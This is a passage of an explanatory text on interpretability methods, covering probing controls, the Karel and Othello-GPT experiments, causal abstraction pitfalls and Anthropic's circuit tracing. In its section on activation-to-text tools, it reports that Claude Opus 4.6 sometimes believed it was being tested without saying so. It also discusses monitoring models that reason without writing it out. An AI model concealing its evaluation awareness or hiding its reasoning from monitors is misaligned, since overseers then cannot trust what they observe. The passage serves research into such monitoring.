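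Selectivity can also rank two layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). With the untrained layers, its selectivity was 20.6. The second layer seems to make it harder for the probe to rely on the word's identity, so more of the accuracy must come from something else.

Other researchers have criticised control tasks. In a control task, "love" always has the same label, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least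 selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels, and they can if they show which word is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a message could convey the correct labels to somebody who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training or many parameters then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

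A probe can be highly selective without reading any record of a property like the key's location. One that found the last colour mentioned, for example, would do well on the real stories and badly on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode such properties.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would be effective when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same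 position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.

### A model that writes programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for the harder problem, which is that a probe may compute the answer itself from a record of the text. They used Karel, a language for teaching programming in which short programs steer a simulated robot around a grid. Their grid was eight by eight, and their five commands moved the robot forward, turned it right or left, and put down or picked up a marker.

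The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training text showed five grids before and after running a program, followed by the program itself, but never showed where the robot was partway through. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token in these texts, then tested it on 10,000 new sets of grids. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the programs it wrote turned all five starting grids into the right final grids.

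During the first half of training, only about 10 per cent of the model's programs were correct, and at one point it answered everything with nine commands to pick up a marker. Its programs then became more varied, but three-quarters of the way through training only 25 per cent were correct. Nearly all of the improvement came in the last quarter.

While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard ran the same commands in a simulator and trained probes to read three things from the activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. At the end of training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 per cent for the linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for a probe with two. In the second half of training, these scores rose roughly in step with the share of correct programs. That fits the idea that the model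 writes better programs because it keeps track of the robot, but many things improve together during training.

The model could have memorized positions from its training texts instead of working them out. To check this, the researchers looked at the robot's state after one to five commands. Every training program was longer than that, so the training texts never included the result of such a short program. The probe with two hidden layers still read the direction correctly in 87 to 89 per cent of these cases. Its accuracy for position fell from 93 per cent after one command to 75 per cent after five, as would happen if small tracking errors accumulated. Memorization probably contributed, since the linear probe read the direction better after six commands than after five.

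Probes could also predict where the robot would be after commands the model had not yet written. The strongest probe scored 77.3 per cent two steps ahead, compared with 75.6 per cent for assuming that nothing would change. One step ahead, it scored 79.2 per cent, below the 83.9 per cent for that assumption. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the assumption starts from the robot's true current state. Even so, these results are weak evidence that the model plans ahead.

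### Changing what the commands mean

The probe might be learning to follow the robot by itself, from activations that contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. Random labels can't test this, because they bear no relation to the program. Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations as they were and changed what the commands meant. In the "flip" version, the commands for right and left swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, all five commands get new meanings. For example, "turn right" moves the robot forward, and "move" turns it left.

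Take a robot facing north and the program "turn right, move". With the original meanings, it ends up one square to the east, facing east. In the flip version it is one square to the west, facing west, and in the adversarial version it is one square to the north, facing west. The researchers ran every program again under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new positions from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the original ones. They did worse:

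| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The drop is larger in the adversarial column, but the comparison isn't quite fair. With the original meanings, two of the five commands turn the robot and two affect only the markers, while in the adversarial version four of the five turn it. A probe working from a list of commands would therefore have more to track, and might do worse for that reason alone.

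The flip version is a mirror image of the original, so it is equally difficult. Its drop is only 1.7 to 5.9 points, but we would expect a small drop even if the model did keep track of the robot, since a probe can easily turn a path into its mirror image. Early in training, before the model could write correct programs, the two versions showed almost no difference, which makes it more likely that the later difference comes from something the model learned.

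The difference almost disappeared when the researchers hid the final grids and had the model process the original programs. The strongest probe then scored 63.8 per cent for the original meanings and 63.7 for the flipped ones. Overall, the results are good evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce activations that reflect what a program does as well as its text. But the model was small and trained only on programs of this kind, so the results don't show how often this happens in a chatbot.

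### Maps of space and time

A better-known 2023 paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied ordinary language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The plotted predictions formed a recognisable map of the world. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines. Many people thought the maps refuted the idea that models learn only surface statistics.

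The probe results are weaker evidence than they look, because text statistics already contain a good deal of geography. People mention neighbouring cities together and in similar contexts. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work on this, including Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan's 2009 paper *Language Encodes Geographical Information* and a study that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth is fictional, so its layout must have come from the way Tolkien's words occur together. The same may be true of much of the map in Llama 2. A fair test would compare the probes with equally careful predictions from counts of which names occur near one another.

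Even if the activations predicted the coordinates much better than such counts did, this would not show that the model uses its activations as a map. The researchers supplied the coordinates, and the probe learned to convert activations into them. When the model answers a question about the distance between two cities, it might use the information the probe extracted, or it might rely on a memorized sentence about the journey.

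### *Before the Choice*

A probe's failure needs to be interpreted as carefully as its success. Sion tested whether a model that chooses one of two paths also represents the path it rejects. Google's Gemma 4 31B received puzzles in which rules connect states with made-up names, and the final states carry rewards. The model had to answer A or B to pick the first step that led to the better reward. Sion used a probe to try to read, from the activations just before the answer, which state came second on the path the model was about to reject.

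For each puzzle, the probe chose from six candidates. The puzzles came in pairs that differed on the rejected path, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe got both puzzles right, so guessing would score about 0.028. Sion fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 293 new pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

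Sion does not conclude that the model fails to represent the path it rejects. Later checks on separate data showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states on the chosen path whose names were printed in the puzzle. Other probes read the model's choice from the activations almost perfectly, so the problem lay at least partly in how this probe matched activations to names. The probe's sensitivity was hardly better than its false-positive rate, so by the formula for a failed search, the result barely changes the probability that the model represents the rejected path.

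A better probe, which represented each name by the model's activations as the model read that name in the puzzle, got up to 69 per cent of the pairs right. But this gave no evidence of anything specific to the rejected path. Only two states came second on a path, one on each, so the rejected path's state could be found by identifying the chosen path's state and picking the other. A method that did this got 82 per cent of the pairs right. An even cruder shortcut had spoiled the first version of the study, where the state to be found always had the lowest reward printed in the puzzle.

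Sion finally gave the rejected path a fork and made pairs of puzzles that differed in which branch led to a reward. The chosen path and the activations for the two candidate names were the same within each pair, so the probe couldn't get the answer from either. This time the probe passed checks on the chosen path, identifying one of its states among twelve candidates 88.6 per cent of the time. On the fork it scored 52.1 per cent, and the difference from the 50 per cent expected by guessing was well within chance. This failure is more informative because the probe had worked on similar questions. But the analysis was exploratory, and the model might still hold the information at another point or in a form this probe can't read.

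### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer tools are meant to describe activations without researchers choosing in advance what to look for. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later computations, averages this over many token positions, and uses the result to list words associated with the current activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor results, and filters out spurious words.

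Other tools produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. They train one copy to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from the description alone:

activations → description → reconstructed activations

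Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, and they included details such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

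This was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, only wording that helps the second copy rebuild the vector. The worry about powerful probes is also stronger here, because the describing copy is itself a language model. If its description reads "the key is in the blue box", it may have found a record of the location, or it may have recovered the words of the story and worked out the location itself. One check would be to give another model only the story and ask it for a similar description. If the two descriptions match, the tool has not shown that the first model had already worked out where the key was.

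In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, whereas it used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model by inspecting its activations, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An imperfect translation of a model's activations can be useful for monitoring if it helps people decide where to look, but showing that a model has a concept requires stronger evidence.

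### Harding's conditions for a representation

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates and discusses them. For the story about Anna, they come to this:

- Information: the pattern carries information about which box the key is in.
- Use: the model uses that information when it completes the story.
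- Misrepresentation: the pattern can indicate the wrong box, and this can explain a wrong answer.

A well-controlled probe can establish the first condition. The second is close to Titus's distinction between carrying information and functioning to carry it. Probe accuracy has no bearing on the second condition, because a model might compute the key's location and still answer with the last colour.

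*Use and usability* (2026) explains why a state can't count as a misrepresentation if we consider only the information it carries. Someone who puts on prism glasses that shift everything to the left will at first reach to the left of an object. Their internal states still depend on what is in front of them as reliably as before, so the states carry just as much information. To call the states wrong, we have to consider what the person uses them for. Similarly, suppose a state in the model changes when Anna "moves" the key but not when she "carries" it. We could say that the state gives the wrong location in stories with "carries", or that it correctly records the last box linked to "moves". A probe's accuracy gives us no reason to prefer either description.

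Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. Wu keeps it and adds that the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only to an observer.

Probes can suggest where to look for misrepresentation. If a probe reads "red" in exactly the stories where the model wrongly answers "red", the model may have based its answer on a mistaken record. But the word "carried" could also have affected the record and the answer separately. To tell which happened, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes, as they have done with Othello-GPT's record of the board.

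## Changing a representation to see whether the model uses it

An intervention is a change made to a model's activations to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If a probe shows that the activations contain the location of Anna's key, an intervention can show whether the model's answer depends on that information.

Take a story in which the key ends up in the blue box. The test has four steps:

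1. State the hypothesis and what follows from it. The model stores the key's location and reads its answer from there, so if we change the stored location to "red", it will answer "red".
2. Locate the activations. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and moving the activations along it makes the probe more likely to report "red".
3. Add a multiple of this direction to the activations and let the remaining layers run as usual.
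4. Compare the new answer with the prediction, and with the effect of a control change, such as one of the same size in a random direction.

The answer "red" would still be ambiguous, because the change may have made the word "red" more probable whatever the question. We can check this by asking which box is empty. If the change altered a record of the location, the model should answer "blue". If the change only made "red" more probable, it will answer "red" again.

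Researchers can also copy activations from one text to another instead of calculating a change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save the activations of one part of the model on this text, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that part's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. If the output doesn't change, the part may still matter, because other parts of a model sometimes take over its function when researchers disturb it.

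### A language model for Othello

The best-known experiment of this type used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Four squares are filled at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs in several parts of the board, and a disc may have changed colour many times since it was placed.

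Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. The researchers didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, and they didn't tell it that B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

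In games it had not seen, the first version's preferred move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To test whether the model had memorised whole games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

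That rules out replaying stored games, but the model might have learned many rules about which moves tend to follow which. The researchers therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong for 1.7 per cent of squares when the model was trained and 26.2 per cent when it was untrained. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20 per cent even with the trained model, so the more powerful probes might have been computing part of the board themselves.

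### Flipping a disc

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used the information. They took a game in progress and chose one disc, such as a white one on E6. Without changing the list of moves, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers because later layers also use earlier information that still describes the original board.

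If there were ten legal moves on the altered board, the researchers took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones missing. They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that can't:

| Average errors per board | Boards a legal game can reach | Boards no legal game can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Activations unchanged | 2.68 | 2.59 |
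| Activations changed | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors, because it takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means about 60 wrong moves across 1,000 boards, so the model's list was perfect for at least 94 per cent of them.

The boards in the last column are the most useful for deciding between the two hypotheses. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the training games contain no examples of what comes next. A model that had only learned which moves follow which could not use those patterns to predict legal moves here, but a model that works out legal moves from a record of the board could do so the same way it does for any other board.

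Kenneth Li's essay *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) explains the reasoning with a story about a crow. The crow, outside a window, hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. One of the friends discovers that the crow has laid out two kinds of birdseed in a grid that matches the board. When they secretly rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to the probe, and rearranging them corresponds to the intervention. Li says he takes no position on whether the crow understands what it hears.

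The experiment mainly compares edited activations with unedited ones, not with randomly changed ones. But a random change would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a particular altered board hundreds of times. The evidence is also stronger because the researchers adjusted the activations to change the probe's output, without using the model's choice of moves as a target. They did pick the starting layer that gave the fewest errors, but that is a much milder form of tuning than targeting the moves directly.

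They used the same technique, flipping each disc in turn, to see which discs a predicted move depended on. In the version trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves experts prefer.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These probes were right for up to 99.6 per cent of squares, while linear probes for black and white were right for at most about 75 per cent.

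The labels "black" and "white" contain the same information as "mine" and "yours" if you know whose turn it is. But black is "mine" on odd-numbered turns and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a piece is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. A linear probe can't compute that combination from the two facts. Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that the record of the board did not have a simple linear form, but they were probing for the wrong property. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that there was hardly any record.

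With the right labels, the intervention became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the activations in each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × (direction for "mine")

Here α sets the size of the change. Turning one of the opponent's discs into the player's own in this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Removing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

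Removing a disc from the model's representation caused fewer errors than changing its colour, but it is weaker evidence that the model keeps a record of the board. An empty square becomes occupied when its name appears in the list of moves and never becomes empty again, so the model could work out which squares are occupied from the list alone. Nanda and colleagues found that the first attention layer already passes on which squares have been played, and that a probe after that layer could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9 per cent of the time. To work out a disc's colour, the model must also take account of every time the disc was flipped.

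They also found that the record of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move, its intermediate layers often contained the correct legal moves before a probe could read the whole board correctly. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the game nears its end, so a simpler method may be enough to find legal moves then. Changing the record still had the predicted effect in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the model uses more than one method at once. Other researchers have since argued that Othello-GPT depends on many partial rules.

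### Seven more models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, so what people had written about the game contributed little to their success.

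Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear transformation that would align one model's activations with another's, and found similarities of 69 to 97 per cent after alignment. They consider this stronger evidence for a representation of the board than the earlier studies provided.

Yuan and Søgaard's comparison is good evidence that the original result was not peculiar to one network, but weaker evidence about what the activations represent. All the models learned from the same kind of move lists, so their activations could be similar because they picked up similar statistics. The same objection applied to the bilingual dictionaries that researchers extracted from word vectors. The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so a shared, accurate method can't explain why their activations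 were similar. Yuan and Søgaard made no interventions, so the evidence that a model *uses* a record of the board still comes from the earlier work.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers use the idea of causal abstraction to state more generally what a successful intervention shows. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can match its variables with parts of the network's activations so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) formally define causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and argue that the definition isn't strict enough.

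Suppose we think a model answers questions about two boxes with the following algorithm. It stores the key's location, L. If the question is "Where is the key?", it answers L, and if the question is "Which box is empty?", it names the other box. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies the value of one variable from a source text into a base text:

| Run | L | Question | Answer |
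|---|---|---|---|
| Base | red | Which box is empty? | blue |
| Source | blue | Where is the key? | blue |
| Base, with L from the source | blue | Which box is empty? | red |

The algorithm predicts "red" in the last row, although the answer to both original texts was "blue". We copy the activations that supposedly hold L from the source into the base and check the model's output. If those activations held only the answer the model was about to give, copying them would produce "blue".

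One such success could be luck, so researchers test many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree) / (swaps tested)

With only two possible answers, guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Flipping discs in Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a similar but more demanding test, because the algorithm specifies a whole set of legal moves.

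### Does Othello-GPT meet Titus's demand?

Titus wants researchers to go beyond high accuracy and show that a causal model built on concepts explains the results better than one built on word statistics.

For Anna's key, a rival algorithm could store the last colour mentioned instead of the key's location. The two algorithms give the same answer for most stories, so the source story has to be one where they differ, such as "Anna moved the key to the blue box. The red box was dusty." We could copy the activations from this story into a base story where the key is in the green box and green is the last colour mentioned. The model should then answer "blue" if the activations hold the key's location and "red" if they hold the last colour. If they hold neither, it will probably still answer "green".

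In the Othello experiment, an explanation based on word statistics would use variables such as how often one move follows another. The researchers did not change the list of moves, so this explanation gives no reason to expect different predictions. If the predictions had stayed the same, there would have been 2.68 errors per board instead of 0.12. The explanation also has no relevant statistics for boards that no game can reach. Titus's objection to the study of BERT doesn't apply either, since Othello-GPT learned only to predict the next move, without labelled boards.

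For one behaviour of one small model, the Othello work meets Titus's demand, at least against the statistical explanations that people have spelled out. A defender of word statistics could still propose another variable, but would have to explain why changing that variable has the same effect as flipping a disc, even on boards that no legal game could produce. The result does not establish what Titus calls semantic understanding. Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 words, and the moves fully determine the board, much as the story determines where Anna's key is. The experiment shows that a model can form a record of what text describes by learning to predict the text, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a model that learns from ordinary writing, or that the record refers to any real board.

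### Changes that open an unused path

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output and still mislead. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three activations, and outputs the same number:

activations = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third activation carries the number to the output. The first also equals x, but the output does not depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

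Suppose the input is 3, so the activations are (3, 0, 3), and we want the network to behave as if the input were 5. We could copy the third activation from a run on 5, which would be the right explanation of how the network works. But suppose we instead copy the component along a direction that combines the first two activations equally. The two runs differ by 2 in the first activation and by nothing in the second. Copying along the combined direction splits this difference between them and adds 1 to each:

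(3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3)

output = 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5

The output matches our prediction because the intervention used information from an activation the output ignores to switch on one that is normally inactive. This match doesn't show that the network stores its input in the first two activations and reads it from there.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Previous work had found that the model passes on a signal about the order of the names, and that one particular layer contributed little to this. The researchers used an automatic search for directions that would make the model prefer the wrong name, both in that layer and in the residual stream, the main channel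 that carries information from layer to layer. They measured how far each change reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100 per cent meaning that the preference disappeared on average:

| Where the direction lies | Whole direction | Without the part that can't affect later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that contributes little | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

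The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. The intervention reduced this preference by 46.7 per cent on a logarithmic scale, to roughly 6.5 to 1. Most of this apparently important effect depended on a part of the direction that has no influence by itself. Replacing all the activations in that layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. In the residual stream, by contrast, the effect hardly depended on the part that has no influence by itself.

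The check in the last column is useful but not decisive. Makelov and colleagues point out that the small network can be described with a different set of axes, in which the misleading direction is the one that carries the signal. In a reply to their work, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention that uses a disconnected part is not inherently wrong. Besides the algebra, Makelov and colleagues also rely on independent evidence about which parts of GPT-2 performed the task.

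### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers often don't know in advance which activations correspond to a variable. Distributed alignment search learns a mapping from activations to variables by adjusting it until the interchange interventions give the predicted outputs. But the mapping may solve the task itself, as a powerful probe can.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, an unlimited choice of mappings makes it possible to match any algorithm to any network that gives the right answers. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output. A mapping can then work like Block's lookup machine. It identifies the two texts from their activations, looks up what the algorithm would answer, and supplies activations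 that lead to that answer. Such a match would be no evidence of how the network itself reaches its answers.

Their experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. The task used sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the algorithm stored the order of the names. Of the Pythia models they tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million had not. With a flexible mapping, the researchers could match the algorithm to models of every size. They even matched it with 100 per cent accuracy to models with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

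In the calculation for a failed search, a method like this has a false-positive rate close to 1. If it finds the algorithm whether or not the network uses it, a success doesn't change the probability that the network uses it. Researchers can help expose this problem by running the same search on an untrained network and by testing the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names that had not appeared in its training sentences, its accuracy fell sharply.

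Restricting the search to linear mappings also helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes that models store concepts linearly. That may usually be true, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. However, some small networks trained to repeat sequences store information non-linearly, and researchers who look only for linear representations are unlikely to find non-linear ones.

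Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also produce false positives. They imagine a model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Its activations also distinguish "man" from "woman", but it doesn't use this difference to choose the verb. A linear mapping can combine the direction for gender with the direction that controls the verb into a single feature. Copying that feature from a sentence about a man into one about a woman, or vice versa, then switches the verb between "is" and "are", so the model appears to make verbs agree with gender even though it doesn't.

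They found such features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and addition. In these cases the model normally uses the second direction, whereas the misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' example was normally inactive. A check for unusual activity might therefore miss the second direction. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for an accurate explanation but not sufficient.

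These objections apply less to the Othello results. Both groups trained their probes only to describe the board, and neither chose its directions by searching for a change that would produce the right moves. Nothing in the method therefore favoured directions that combine a representation the model doesn't use with whatever controls its output. A probe may still pick up something that merely correlates with a disc's colour, but changing that would be unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for so many different boards.

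### Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Othello-GPT is far simpler than the models people use. In a March 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic intervened on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how they first found parts of its activations that people could interpret, using a method that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues developed. The method replaces some of the model's layers with a trained substitute in which only a few of many features are active at once, so that each feature can often be matched with a concept. For a given prompt, the researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

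One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed an intermediate step in which features for Texas were active, although the model could have learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California.

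This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. A direct link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. The researchers also found signs of such a direct link, so the model seems to have used both routes. But the experiment reveals less about what the Texas features represent. "Texas" and "Austin" often occur together in text, as do "California" and "Sacramento", so each step could be an association between words. There would be stronger evidence that the features represent a state if changing them also changed the model's answers to other questions, such as those about borders, governors and the distance to Mexico.

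### Rhymes chosen in advance

The researchers also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for possible rhyming words, including "rabbit", were already active before it began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added the features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The changes therefore affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one.

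That rules out the idea that the model considers only the next word. It is weaker evidence that the model has a concept of rabbits, because a feature for the word "rabbit", representing its spelling and the words it usually appears with, might have been enough to guide how the model wrote the line.

### How much the traces explain

The Anthropic researchers said their traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show what the model can do in some instances, not how it typically works. The researchers also wrote in their blog post that even for short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that people took a few hours to interpret the result. The trace describes the substitute layers, which may introduce errors, so the researchers checked their explanations by intervening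 on the original model.

The success rate of about a quarter is closer to an estimate of the method's sensitivity than of how often the model uses concepts instead of surface statistics. A trace can fail because the method is too crude, and a successful trace may reveal a rule about words. Because the method's sensitivity seems low, a failed trace is only weak evidence that the model has no intermediate step like the one for Texas.

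Newer tools that translate activations into sentences can't replace interventions, because their training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. For most of what a large model does, nobody has yet done an intervention as thorough as flipping the discs in Othello-GPT.

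## When a model combines partial rules: addition as a worked case

When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it seemed to identify Texas as an intermediate step, but also to use a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Even a single answer can therefore depend on both statistics and a concept. A model may have memorised some cases of a task, learned heuristics for others and acquired a general method as well, and all three may affect what it writes. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives right answers over a limited range of cases, such as repeating the last colour mentioned in a story about Anna's key.

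Addition is a good test case for such a mixture because the right answers are undisputed and several groups have looked inside models to see how they add. The same problem occurs in other areas, and some of the clearest examples come from games, maps and planets.

### Good predictions from an incoherent inside

Othello-GPT contains many local rules, some of which Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, drawing on work from 2024. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Others detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common near the end, such as those at the edge of the board.

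This is compatible with the experiments in which flipping a disc in the model's record of the board changed its predicted moves, because a model can use many special-case rules to fill in and read a single record. The clock neurons, however, can favour a move whatever the record contains.

A model's picture of its subject can also contain errors that rarely affect its answers. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable routes through Manhattan, but the street map the researchers recovered from it included nonexistent flyovers and direct connections between streets. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes.

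The failures with diversions are the more telling evidence, because a driver with an accurate map can find a way around a closed street, while one who has only memorised routes cannot. The results count against the model having an accurate map of all of Manhattan, but it might still have had a good map of the busiest parts.

In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it a little further to output the forces acting on the planets, the forces it gave did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. This is evidence that the model had not been using Newtonian forces to predict the orbits. It may still have used some other general method, as Johannes Kepler did when he described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

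Akarsh Kumar and colleagues made a related argument the same year using tiny networks that each draw one picture. Some of the networks had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose the images they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the networks were organised differently inside. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one parameter could open and close the mouth. Changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation fractured and entangled, and suspect that large models have it too.

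That suspicion goes beyond the experiment, because a network that draws one skull never has to draw the mouth in other positions. A language model has to handle many variations of the same situation, which may favour better organisation. The experiment does show that two networks can give the same answers while differing greatly inside. For the story about Anna, a fractured model might keep one record for keys, another for cups and a third for anything that somebody "carries". It could answer every test question correctly until a story required it to combine these records.

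### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that people should stop asking whether models understand and ask which kind of understanding a model has of what. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds:
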